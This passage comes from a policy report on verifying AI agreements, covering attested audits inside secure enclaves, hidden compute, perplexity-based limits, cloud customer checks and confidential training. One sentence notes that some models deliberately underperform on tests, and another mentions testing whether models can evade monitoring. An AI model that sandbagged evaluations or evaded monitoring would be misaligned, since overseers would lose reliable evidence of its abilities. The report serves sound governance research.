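Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that keeps the tests and the weights from the opposite party:

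1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the code that marks the answers.
2. A TEE starts from a published program and attests to it. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then send in the weights and the tests, encrypted so that only the TEE can read them.
3. The TEE runs the tests and produces a single combined score.
4. It signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the model and the tests, and publishes the statement in a public log.
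5. When a member of the public later uses the model, another TEE checks the weights against the log and signs each answer, which shows that it came from the audited model.

The last step stops a developer from submitting a safe model for the audit and serving a different one to the public.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They sent the model 500 prompts for each of three tests, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

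| Measure | Processor, in the enclave | Processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the cost of the protected audit at 2.2 times that of an audit on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of one on a GPU. The second figure is too low, because it matches the price of using the processor without the enclave. The protected audit cost about 48 times as much as the GPU audit, based on the prices in the table. Most of the difference comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor, which this type of enclave requires. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with confidential mode could reduce the overhead to about five times.

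The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so it ran a version compressed to 4-bit numbers. The protocol lets a developer submit a compressed model for the audit and serve the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. But the 16-bit model run on the GPU scored 7.5 percentage points higher on general knowledge. Part of that gap came from a different context size, but an audit of the compressed version might still miss a dangerous ability that only the full version has.

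A signed score also doesn't prove that the model performed as well as it could, since some models deliberately underperform in tests. Both parties must also trust Amazon, which makes the protected hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. The score would then be harder to fake, but the risk of theft would rise because breaking any one of the TEEs would expose the weights and the tests.

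### A data centre that belongs to neither side

Between rival states, neither would let the other own the machine on which such a test runs. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states build, inspect and guard. A check on a training run would work as follows:

1. While the run is in progress, trusted hardware in the developer's data centre produces commitments to the data, code and weights.
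2. The developer's state later sends the actual files, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. Software there confirms that the files match the commitments.
4. The other state sends in its tests, which it can keep secret.
5. Only the results leave the building.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One uses the confidential computing features that some leading AI chips already have, which would allow a quick start but require trusting the chip makers. The other uses new network hardware that commits to all the traffic between machines, much like the taps in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' blueprint. This hardware doesn't need the most advanced chips, so rival states could manufacture it together in older factories. States could also use both methods, so that a forger would have to defeat two systems that rely on different suppliers.

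The neutral data centre would be an exceptional target for spies because it would hold several states' most valuable models. The host country could also seize it if the agreement collapsed. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that its location would affect how states view the risk of a party leaving the agreement, and they list keeping its data safe from every party as a problem for further research.

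If tests are secret, a state could also disguise an attempt to learn about its rival's military systems as a safety test. Harack and colleagues call for "meta-evaluations" to show that a secret test does what its owner claims, but they accept that these may never be perfect.

The location of the chips can be a military secret. Inspectors want to confirm that every chip is where the other state declared it to be, but an army that depends on those chips does not want an enemy to know where to attack. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine and fit with monitors before the army moved them to an undisclosed location.

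### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues include both methods in a scheme of six verification layers. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and using them together would guard against failures in individual layers.

| Layer | Evidence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records made by the chip itself | Shows the most about how chips are used | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
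| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, with repeats of declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
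| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | May need no cooperation | Hard for third parties to confirm |

Harack and colleagues' two methods correspond to the chip features and the network taps. The layers are less independent than they appear in the table. If the records from the chips, taps and sensors all go to one jointly guarded cluster for analysis, a state that corrupts the cluster defeats those three layers at once, though not the layers that rely on people.

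Baker and colleagues also divide the verifier's task into two parts. The verifier has to confirm that declared uses of computing were as described and met the rules, and that there were no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

### A second job on the same machine

Attestation helps mainly with declared uses. Gloria Z gives the example of a company that declares that its data centre runs only certain approved models. An auditor can check one virtual machine's attestation and confirm that the machine runs approved software. But the host's hypervisor can start a second virtual machine on the same hardware and run something else there. Because the two machines are isolated from each other, the first one's report is accurate but contains no information about the second.

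Completeness therefore requires an upper limit on the computing that nobody has accounted for. Gloria Z works out how low that limit must be for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator diverts 1% of the capacity, the hidden work runs at

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose fellowship programme supported Gloria Z's work, has proposed a treaty with a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations. The hidden GPUs would reach it in 10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, which is close to Gloria Z's rough figure of 100 days. Both figures assume that the chips run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, a more realistic rate for training, they would need about 290 days.

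The margin shrinks as data centres grow. In a cluster of 220,000 such GPUs, about as many processors as SpaceX's Colossus 1 has, 1% of the GPUs running at full speed would reach the threshold in just over five days. Even 32 of them could reach it in a year, so a verifier would have to account for all but about 0.015% of the cluster to rule that out.

Baker and colleagues have an easier task because they consider only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Two thousand such GPUs could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, roughly sixteen times MIRI's threshold. Their verification layers might catch a violation of that size but miss a smaller one that still broke MIRI's stricter treaty.

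Gloria Z suggests combining several kinds of evidence to find hidden work:

- **Power and network meters.** Training and inference leave different patterns, which an inspector can compare with the declared work. But Ansari notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.
- **Memory challenges.** The inspector asks a GPU for a quick calculation on weights that should already be in its memory. If the operator has replaced them with another model, the GPU cannot answer in time.
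- **Repeated work.** An operator could declare that a job took 100 GPU-hours when it took 90, and use the other ten in secret. Repeating randomly chosen jobs would expose the exaggeration.

A counter built into each chip would be more direct, because it would record every operation regardless of which virtual machine requested it. Ansari describes a design in which each chip would contain 10,000 small security blocks that track how much computing the chip may still do. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. The H100 already has performance counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers these existing counters the weakest option against a determined opponent.

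None of these methods can find a data centre that inspectors don't know about. A state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but it has no comparable way to prove it has no hidden site. To look for hidden sites, a verifier needs chip tracking, satellite and infrared images, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

### How soon any of this could work

Estimates of when such checks could be ready vary with the method.

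| Source | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on computing in data centres | Not verifiable now, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| Harack and colleagues | New hardware outside the AI chip | Perhaps only several months to design, build and install |
| Baker and colleagues | Chip features, taps and sensors | Probably possible to evade until research advances substantially |
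| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Some assurance with little preparation |
| Ansari | Counters built into AI chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |
| Gloria Z | Proof that declarations are complete | No settled design |

The estimate of several months is the least convincing. Harack and colleagues themselves say many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of installing network hardware at scale, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept using similar taps to take about three years. All these verdicts are judgements based on published research and, in Baker and colleagues' case, 18 interviews with experts. Nobody has tested a complete system against a state that was trying to cheat.

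Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most, including counters and proofs of training, are the least mature. If work on the counters had started in 2026, they would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may be making advanced chips, in which case a treaty would have to include more manufacturers. Ansari would make the technical requirements easier to meet by asking, as nuclear inspectors do, for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it rather than hardware that nobody can break.

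AI may advance faster than the hardware needed to check an agreement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in November 2026 that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. An agreement needed that soon would depend mostly on people, since the hardware would not be ready.

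### Inspectors who learn or control too much

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also leak sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. They want both sides to vet monitoring devices thoroughly and restrict what the devices can do, because a tap that reads gradients to check a training run could pass them to a foreign intelligence service. They also want to leave smaller users alone by monitoring only very large amounts of computing. A threshold as low as MIRI's makes that harder, because a few dozen chips could exceed it and inspectors would have to watch many more organisations.

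Tools that can enforce a rule as well as check it raise concerns about power. Under some of the designs Ansari reviews, a chip would stop working after a licensed number of operations. Whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's data centres, for good or bad reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action. This protects against abuse, but a state that breaks the rules could block its own punishment if it is one of those parties.

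Gloria Z is more hopeful that surveillance can be limited. If software inside a TEE enforces the rules and reports only summaries, an inspector doesn't need to read anyone's conversations. Outsiders could use the same attestations to check that a government is not using AI to spy on its citizens. They would still need to know that the attestations cover all of the government's AI computing, because it could run its surveillance on a second virtual machine.

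### Limits that laboratories might set for one another

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit based on what a model can do. Pachocki called on developers to agree on levels of perplexity that none of them would pass until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ* over a text of *n* tokens, then

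loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ* and perplexity = exp(loss).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits that could change as safeguards improve, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They want the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common rules. A company will be more willing to pause if it can check that its rivals are pausing too.

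OpenAI's published figures don't allow such a check. The company measured perplexity on text from its own internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A rival cannot repeat the measurement without that code, and OpenAI could not share it without revealing trade secrets. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures are also hard to compare because developers use different test and training data. Publishing even a few figures meant trading some security for transparency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's concession that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

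The protocol in *Attestable Audits* could in principle ease both problems by letting an auditor measure every company's model on the same secret text inside a TEE and publish only the loss. The companies would still have to agree that the text was a fair test, and a developer could still manipulate the result. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a very capable model could surely do without the letter "Z", but would then predict ordinary text worse and so appear weaker than it was. They conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other proposals for slowing AI development.

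Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises a more basic objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He notes that the loss describes a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. IT之家 reports his comparison of OpenAI's models, which uses Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
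|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Even a perfectly verified loss would therefore be poor evidence that a developer had kept its models' abilities below an agreed level. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company.

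Anthropic has already begun working with such auditors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, proposes that the law require "embedded evaluators", who would have much the same access as employees. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei also wants companies to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

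Anthropic's promises show why outsiders might want such evaluators. The company said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. The post concedes that Anthropic's stock-market filing also disclosed a delay, and that a false statement there carries legal risk.

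An embedded evaluator could check the start date of a training run. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for research on more capable models would be harder to check, because it exempts safety research and the company decides what counts as safety. A log or an attestation can show which program ran, but someone has to judge the purpose of an experiment. Relying on evaluators also brings back the trade-off between secrecy and verification, since rivals would have to trust them to report violations and the company would have to trust them with secrets that they could sell or pass to a government.

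Evaluators inside American companies would not tell Washington what Chinese developers are doing. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead should be and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. A treaty with working inspections could make the lead matter less, because each side could see whether the other was complying. But Qian argues that the fear of losing to China is partly psychological and leads people to overreact to selective evidence. If so, even sound inspection results might not persuade American leaders to slow down.

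## When the host can no longer see misuse

Embedded evaluators and treaties mainly concern the largest developers. For everyone else, a government could require the cloud companies that rent out chips to identify their customers, notice dangerous training runs and report them. Confidential training weakens this plan, because a host that cannot read a job cannot tell whether it trains a model to detect tumours or to break into computer networks. How much this matters depends on how much hosts now learn by reading their customers' work, and on whether they could get the same information another way.

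### Cloud companies as monitors

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed version of the plan. Hosts would secure the models in their data centres, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers declare, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do similar work when they check customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

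A bank works mostly from names, amounts and dates. Heim and colleagues propose that hosts likewise rely mainly on metadata, such as a job's size and duration, rather than its content. Hosts already collect much of this metadata for billing and maintenance. The table shows what confidential training would change.

| Information | Ordinary training | Confidential training |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity and payment details | Host sees it | Host sees it |
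| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Host sees it | Host sees it |
| Power use and volume of network traffic | Host sees it | Host sees it |
| How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some hosts collect it | Host may lose some of it |
| Code, data and settings | Host could read them but normally doesn't | Host cannot read them |
| Purpose | Customer's word, which the host could check against the content | Customer's word |

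The loss in the last two rows is smaller than it looks because hosts seldom use the ability that confidential training removes. According to Heim and colleagues, hosts do not look at customers' data without permission unless they need to keep the machines working or the law compels them. But they do look when someone has a reason to. After a serious incident, the host of a sealed job could give investigators the customer's name and the hours rented, but any files it handed over would be encrypted. Hosts also need to see content to meet some existing legal duties, such as detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material.

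### A large run and a small fine-tune

Encryption does little to hide a very large pretraining run. The American executive order of 2023 required reports on runs above 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching this figure in 90 days takes around 60,000 NVIDIA H100 chips at 34% of full speed. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, the number is somewhat lower:

10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 38,000 chips.

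Either way, very few customers can rent that many chips, and the host knows from its invoices who they are. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours rented also gives the host an upper limit on the size of any single job the customer ran there, even if it knows nothing else about the job.

A customer could divide the run among several hosts. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult if the threshold sits slightly above current models. The next generation typically needs about ten times as much computing, so the customer would have to find more than ten hosts with large clusters. They also propose that hosts record how fast a customer can compute, which could expose someone who trains a model in instalments at one host after another.

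A chip's power use can show whether it was training a model or running one, which an invoice doesn't. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by a single NVIDIA H200 as it ran 17 open language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. A chip in confidential mode still draws power, so the method should still work, although encryption might alter the pattern. A customer who disguises the job is a harder test. Gargiulo also recorded attempts at this, and in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), 59 of the 93 training jobs studied were disguised as something else.

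A small harmful fine-tune does not stand out in any of these records. Suppose a customer trains an open model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of harmful text. By the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND*, this takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

about 24 million times fewer than the reporting threshold. Eight H100s at 40% of full speed would finish in 22 minutes. The host would see a short job on one server, much like a hospital's.

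Power monitoring won't help much here, even if it can recognise training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre as one dominant job, with smaller training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. Its detector looks for the dominant job, and the data are simulated. But small jobs can matter too. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists fine-tuning a smaller existing model as one of four known ways to obtain a very capable model without crossing a training threshold.

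For small jobs, then, only the content could distinguish a harmful customer from a harmless one, and confidential training hides it. Even when an inspector can read the fine-tuning data, they cannot always tell from the examples how the finished model will behave.

### Rules about identity and rules about purpose

Hosts can follow rules about who their customers are and how much computing those customers use without reading any of the customers' code or data. Rules about what the computing is used for are harder to follow. US proposals have included both kinds of rules.

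In early 2024 the US Department of Commerce issued its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, which would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report transactions that could lead to the training of certain AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, pointed out that the cloud companies would have had to judge whether a customer might be training a large model useful for malicious hacking. A host can tell from chip-hours that a model is large, but the model's abilities depend partly on data and code that the host cannot see when training is confidential. The rule was still only a proposal in March 2025, after the government had revoked the executive order behind it.

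A newer rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, relies mostly on the customer's identity. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose parent company has its headquarters, in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence.

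The threshold equals the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 34% of full speed, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a fiftieth of the old reporting threshold. But the harmful fine-tune in the example above needs only eight chips.

BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre is "unable to provide" enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

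None of these checks requires access to a training job, but two other parts of the rule depend on the job's purpose. Data centres are exempt if they provide computing only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the licence requirement also covers remote access used to train models for the restricted companies. A host that could read the job might confirm that it was a recommender system, but could not tell from the training code who would receive the finished model. A confidential host would have to trust the customer on both points or demand an attestation of the program. It is unclear whether a host that had deliberately made itself unable to inspect the job would count as "unable to provide" the information.

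The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale questions whether BIS can regulate remote access without a new law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to allow this, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 (Caixin Global, 2026), but it has not become law. Malaysia plans a rule that relies only on metadata, requiring data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA).

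### SpaceX's right to reclaim its computers

A host can also choose to police its customers even if no law requires it. After SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX could take its computers back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) reports the statement and notes that the formal press release did not include it, so its legal force is uncertain.

To use such a right fairly, SpaceX would need evidence of what the AI had done. If the workloads were sealed, it would have to rely on public reports and Anthropic's account. Before the deal, Musk relied on conversations with senior Anthropic staff about how they make Claude safe, according to posts that Willison quotes. Reading the workloads would provide better evidence but would also expose a competitor's model to SpaceX.

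### What readable workloads expose

A host that can read any customer's jobs to look for misuse can also read them to copy a competitor's methods, and a government can order it to hand them over. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to assist intelligence work when directed. Neither example is specific to training jobs, but a single medical training job could contain the records of every patient in a hospital.

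Heim and colleagues want hosts to act as monitors but also recommend confidential computing, because it could stop governments from forcing hosts to hand over sensitive data. They warn that customers who distrust a country's oversight may move to hosts elsewhere, leaving regulators able to see less than before. Gloria Z considers the erosion of privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst ways that governance could fail.

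Metadata can be intrusive too. Identity checks collect official documents, bank details and the locations from which people log in. The 2024 proposal drew criticism on privacy grounds because it would have covered all foreign cloud customers, including those with no connection to AI. Heim and colleagues would limit the checks to the few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model. This would protect the privacy of almost everyone else, but it would also miss harmful fine-tuning runs that need few chips.

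The civil-liberties argument is persuasive against routine reading of everyone's computing jobs. It is less persuasive against a court-ordered search of one suspect's jobs, which a judge can limit and review. Sealed hardware prevents both kinds of access, so people who accept targeted searches have a reason to want some form of check.

### A check inside the protected region

The main response to this problem is to move the misuse check into the trusted execution environment (TEE). *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) points out that programs inside a TEE work on readable data. A program there could inspect the data and report only its conclusion.

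For finished models, Gloria Z would make every request pass through safety filters and access rules inside the TEE. The system could confirm that a user was an adult, for example, without the company learning who the user was. Applied to a fine-tuning job, the same idea might work as follows:

1. The regulator and the host approve a training program that includes the check, and publish its hash.
2. The program starts in a TEE. The host and the customer both verify the attestation, and the host refuses to run any other program.
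3. The customer releases the key, and the program decrypts the data.
4. The check examines the data, identifies the starting model and counts the operations.
5. The host learns only whether the job passed. If it did, the program trains the model and returns the encrypted weights to the customer.

Researchers have built some of the parts. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system hashes each record as the training program reads it, which could prove that the check covered the data actually used. The program could also test the finished model before releasing it, as Schnabl and colleagues do in their audits. But in 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use, and that researchers had studied them less for training than for testing finished models.

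Approved programs suit routine fine-tuning, where many customers can use the same code, but they work poorly for a leading developer because its engineers constantly change their secret training code. Fortunately, metadata already reveals the developer's large training runs.

The reliability of the check depends on the claim being checked. Counting operations or matching the hash of a starting model gives a definite answer. Whether a dataset serves a harmful purpose is a matter of judgement, and the classifier used to assess it will sometimes be wrong.

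### Who writes the check, and who may change it

A hospital would want to read the check's code to make sure it doesn't copy patient records. But a customer who can read the code can also find out in advance what the check misses. The regulator could show the code only to independent examiners, but then the hospital has to trust them.

A check that reports only yes or no can still be used for surveillance. Someone could write it to find out whether a dataset mentions a particular journalist or patient. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility among 2²⁰, or about a million. The parties therefore have to control both what the check looks for and how much it reports.

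They also have to agree on who can update it. New kinds of misuse will require new checks, and each version has a different hash. If customers' software accepts every update automatically, whoever controls the updates can add a search for political material. If each customer must approve every update, a harmful customer can refuse the new version. To prevent that, the host would have to turn away everyone who had not yet accepted it.

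One compromise is to require the regulator, the host and a body that represents customers to approve each version of the check, and to record its hash in a public log, as Meta does for WhatsApp. The log guards against a secret version for one customer but not against a bad check that applies to every customer, so somebody independent still has to read the code.

### What happens after a false alarm

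Even an accurate check will mostly flag innocent customers if harmful jobs are rare. Suppose hosts run 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a year, and 100 are harmful. A check that catches 90% of the harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about eleven alarms in twelve are false. A hospital that studies dangerous infections would be an obvious candidate for a false alarm, because its records resemble material a regulator worries about.

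Heim and colleagues raise a similar concern about classifiers that use only metadata. They note that a 5% error rate may be too high when the result is a report to a regulator, and suggest asking the customer for an explanation before going further.

Gloria Z proposes sending flagged material from conversations with finished models to a second private system, which would make the moderation decision under its own privacy rules. In the example above, if a second system dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept all the correct ones, 90 harmful jobs and about 50 innocent ones would remain. People could review that many, but they would need to see at least some of the data. The hospital might not be allowed to show them its records, even to prove that its job was innocent.

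The program also has to handle the job during the review. Stopping at every alarm would delay hundreds of innocent customers, but continuing as normal would give a harmful customer the finished weights before anyone had decided. A middle course is to complete the training but keep the weights sealed until the review ends, though the customer may then pay for a model it never receives.

### Customers with their own machines

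Checks imposed by hosts have no effect on people who own their computers. Ansari says regulators could already use hosts' billing records for monitoring, but notes that these records do not cover privately owned machines. The harmful fine-tune needs only one server with eight chips, which a company or a criminal group could buy.

Large developers with their own data centres are also outside the scheme, because the customer and the host are the same company, which has good reason to file a false report. Heim and colleagues suggest covering these developers with direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and rules like those for companies that run their own banks. Inspectors can find a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, but they have little chance of finding every private server.

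A ban on confidential hosting would not cover those servers either, so a determined wrongdoer could buy one and avoid the host. The ban would preserve the ability to investigate people who rent, including careless ones and those who cannot afford their own hardware, but hospitals and other lawful customers would have to leave their data readable by the host.

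## What confidential training costs and when it is worth paying

In tests on single servers, confidential mode made fine-tuning take 9% to 48% longer. The owner of the data or the model also has to commit staff time, faces delays when something breaks and has fewer chips to choose from. Whether confidential training is worthwhile depends on how much harm a theft would do and how well a cheaper safeguard would work.

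### Keeping a sealed machine running

When an ordinary training job crashes, the host's engineers can log in, read the error messages and inspect the memory. They cannot do this with a sealed job, so the customer's engineers have to find the fault themselves, with fewer tools. Tinfoil offers a debug mode in an isolated environment, which helps with faults that appear quickly on test data. But a fault that depends on the real records, or appears only after two weeks of training, may be hard to reproduce there.

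Confidential training also slows down technical support. In October 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, announced a security scheme that lets its staff access a customer's machines only with the customer's approval, for a stated purpose and for as long as the task takes. If a fault stops 1,000 GPUs at night and nobody can approve the repair for five hours, the customer pays for 5,000 idle GPU-hours, or $15,000 at an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour. After a break-in, the host can examine its own network records but not the sealed job's memory, so the customer has to work out what the intruder took.

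Updates also need more care. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the firmware and driver combinations that work in confidential mode. One version of the Hopper server firmware could make a GPU disconnect during start-up, and a customer who installs version 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. This restriction improves security by preventing a host from reinstalling firmware with a known flaw, but it also prevents engineers from rolling back a bad update, which is the usual remedy.

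Every change to the training code changes its measurement, so someone has to review the change, rebuild the program and give the key broker the new hash. If a team changes its code once a day during a 90-day run and each review takes four hours, the reviews take 45 eight-hour working days.

Small customers may have to rent more GPUs than they need. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, the company's design for protected containers requires every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. A hospital that needs one GPU would therefore have to rent a whole server, which often has eight.

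Lost keys are the rarest of these problems and potentially the most expensive. CoreWeave lets customers keep the keys to their stored data, so it can't read the data or recover it for a customer who loses the key. If a developer lost its only key two thirds of the way through a $100 million run and the machines then stopped, it would lose about $67 million of work. To reduce this risk, the developer could use Shamir's secret sharing to split a backup key among five officers so that any three can restore it, although a thief could then try to recruit three of them.

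### Which AI chips offer the protection

In early 2026, elsiejang1 found that only NVIDIA's AI chips had confidential computing built in. Support has since widened, but chipmakers mean different things by "confidential computing."

On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA extended its confidential computing support from eight-GPU Blackwell servers to its 72-GPU Grace Blackwell racks and eight-GPU Rubin servers, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. It also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets leading developers run their own software directly on dedicated servers in other companies' clouds. NVIDIA does not list confidential computing among the Grace processor's features, so a developer should ask how the Grace Blackwell racks protect data in main memory.

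AMD's earlier GPUs had no protected region of their own and relied on the processor's TEE. Its MI455X, launched on 23 July 2026, supports a TEE with "Trusted I/O". The name suggests that the GPU joins a protected region created by the processor, in which case a flaw in the processor could still expose the job. AMD's white paper describes a circuit that can encrypt traffic among up to 72 GPUs. This encryption is optional, so a customer needs evidence that the host has switched it on.

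Google's representative said that TPUs lacked confidential computing, but Google also says it has extended its security hardware to TPUs, from the sixth generation onwards, for Private AI Compute, its service for handling users' personal requests in the cloud. Only attested programs run there, and administrators cannot get in. The Hacker News (2025) reports that these machines rely on an AMD-based TEE. Google's two statements can both be true if the protection surrounds the TPU but is not built into it. Google designs the chips and runs the service, so users still have to trust it for both. Google also offers cloud customers confidential machines with NVIDIA GPUs, including a smaller type that it released as a preview in June 2026.

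Amazon said in 2024 that its Trainium2 chip would support end-to-end encryption of data, according to AWSInsider (2024). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises on its current page that no Amazon operator can reach data sent to an AI chip, but it lists memory encryption only for ordinary processors.

| Maker | What its documents describe | What a developer hiding a run from the host would still need |
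|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Confidential mode on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin | Fast protected links between racks |
| AMD | TEE support and optional link encryption on the MI455X | Independent tests of speed and security |
| Google | Attested TPU machines for Google's own service | A similar TPU service for cloud customers |
| Amazon | No operator access to data on AI chips | Memory encryption on Trainium |

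These differences matter because leading developers use several kinds of chip. According to elsiejang1, Anthropic trains and runs models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. If Anthropic insisted on protection built into the chip, it would have to keep its most sensitive work off much of its hardware, and waiting for suitable chips could set it back more than a 9% slowdown would.

### Cheaper ways to keep a host out

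Amazon has the most developed version of a contract with audits. In a presentation, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Amazon engineer Wilson (2026) says nobody can log in to the host machines or read customers' memory. Amazon writes these limits into its service terms and logs administrative commands, and NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. In 2026 Amazon added a component that isolates virtual machines from each other, with 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof that it works correctly.

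The protection comes with every machine of this type, and customers do not have to change their code. But the review predates the new component, and the proof concerns leaks between virtual machines. Neither the review nor the proof would stop Amazon from replacing the system under a government order. CoreWeave argues that customers should not have to rely on a provider's promises, but its own scheme includes a promise not to train on their data.

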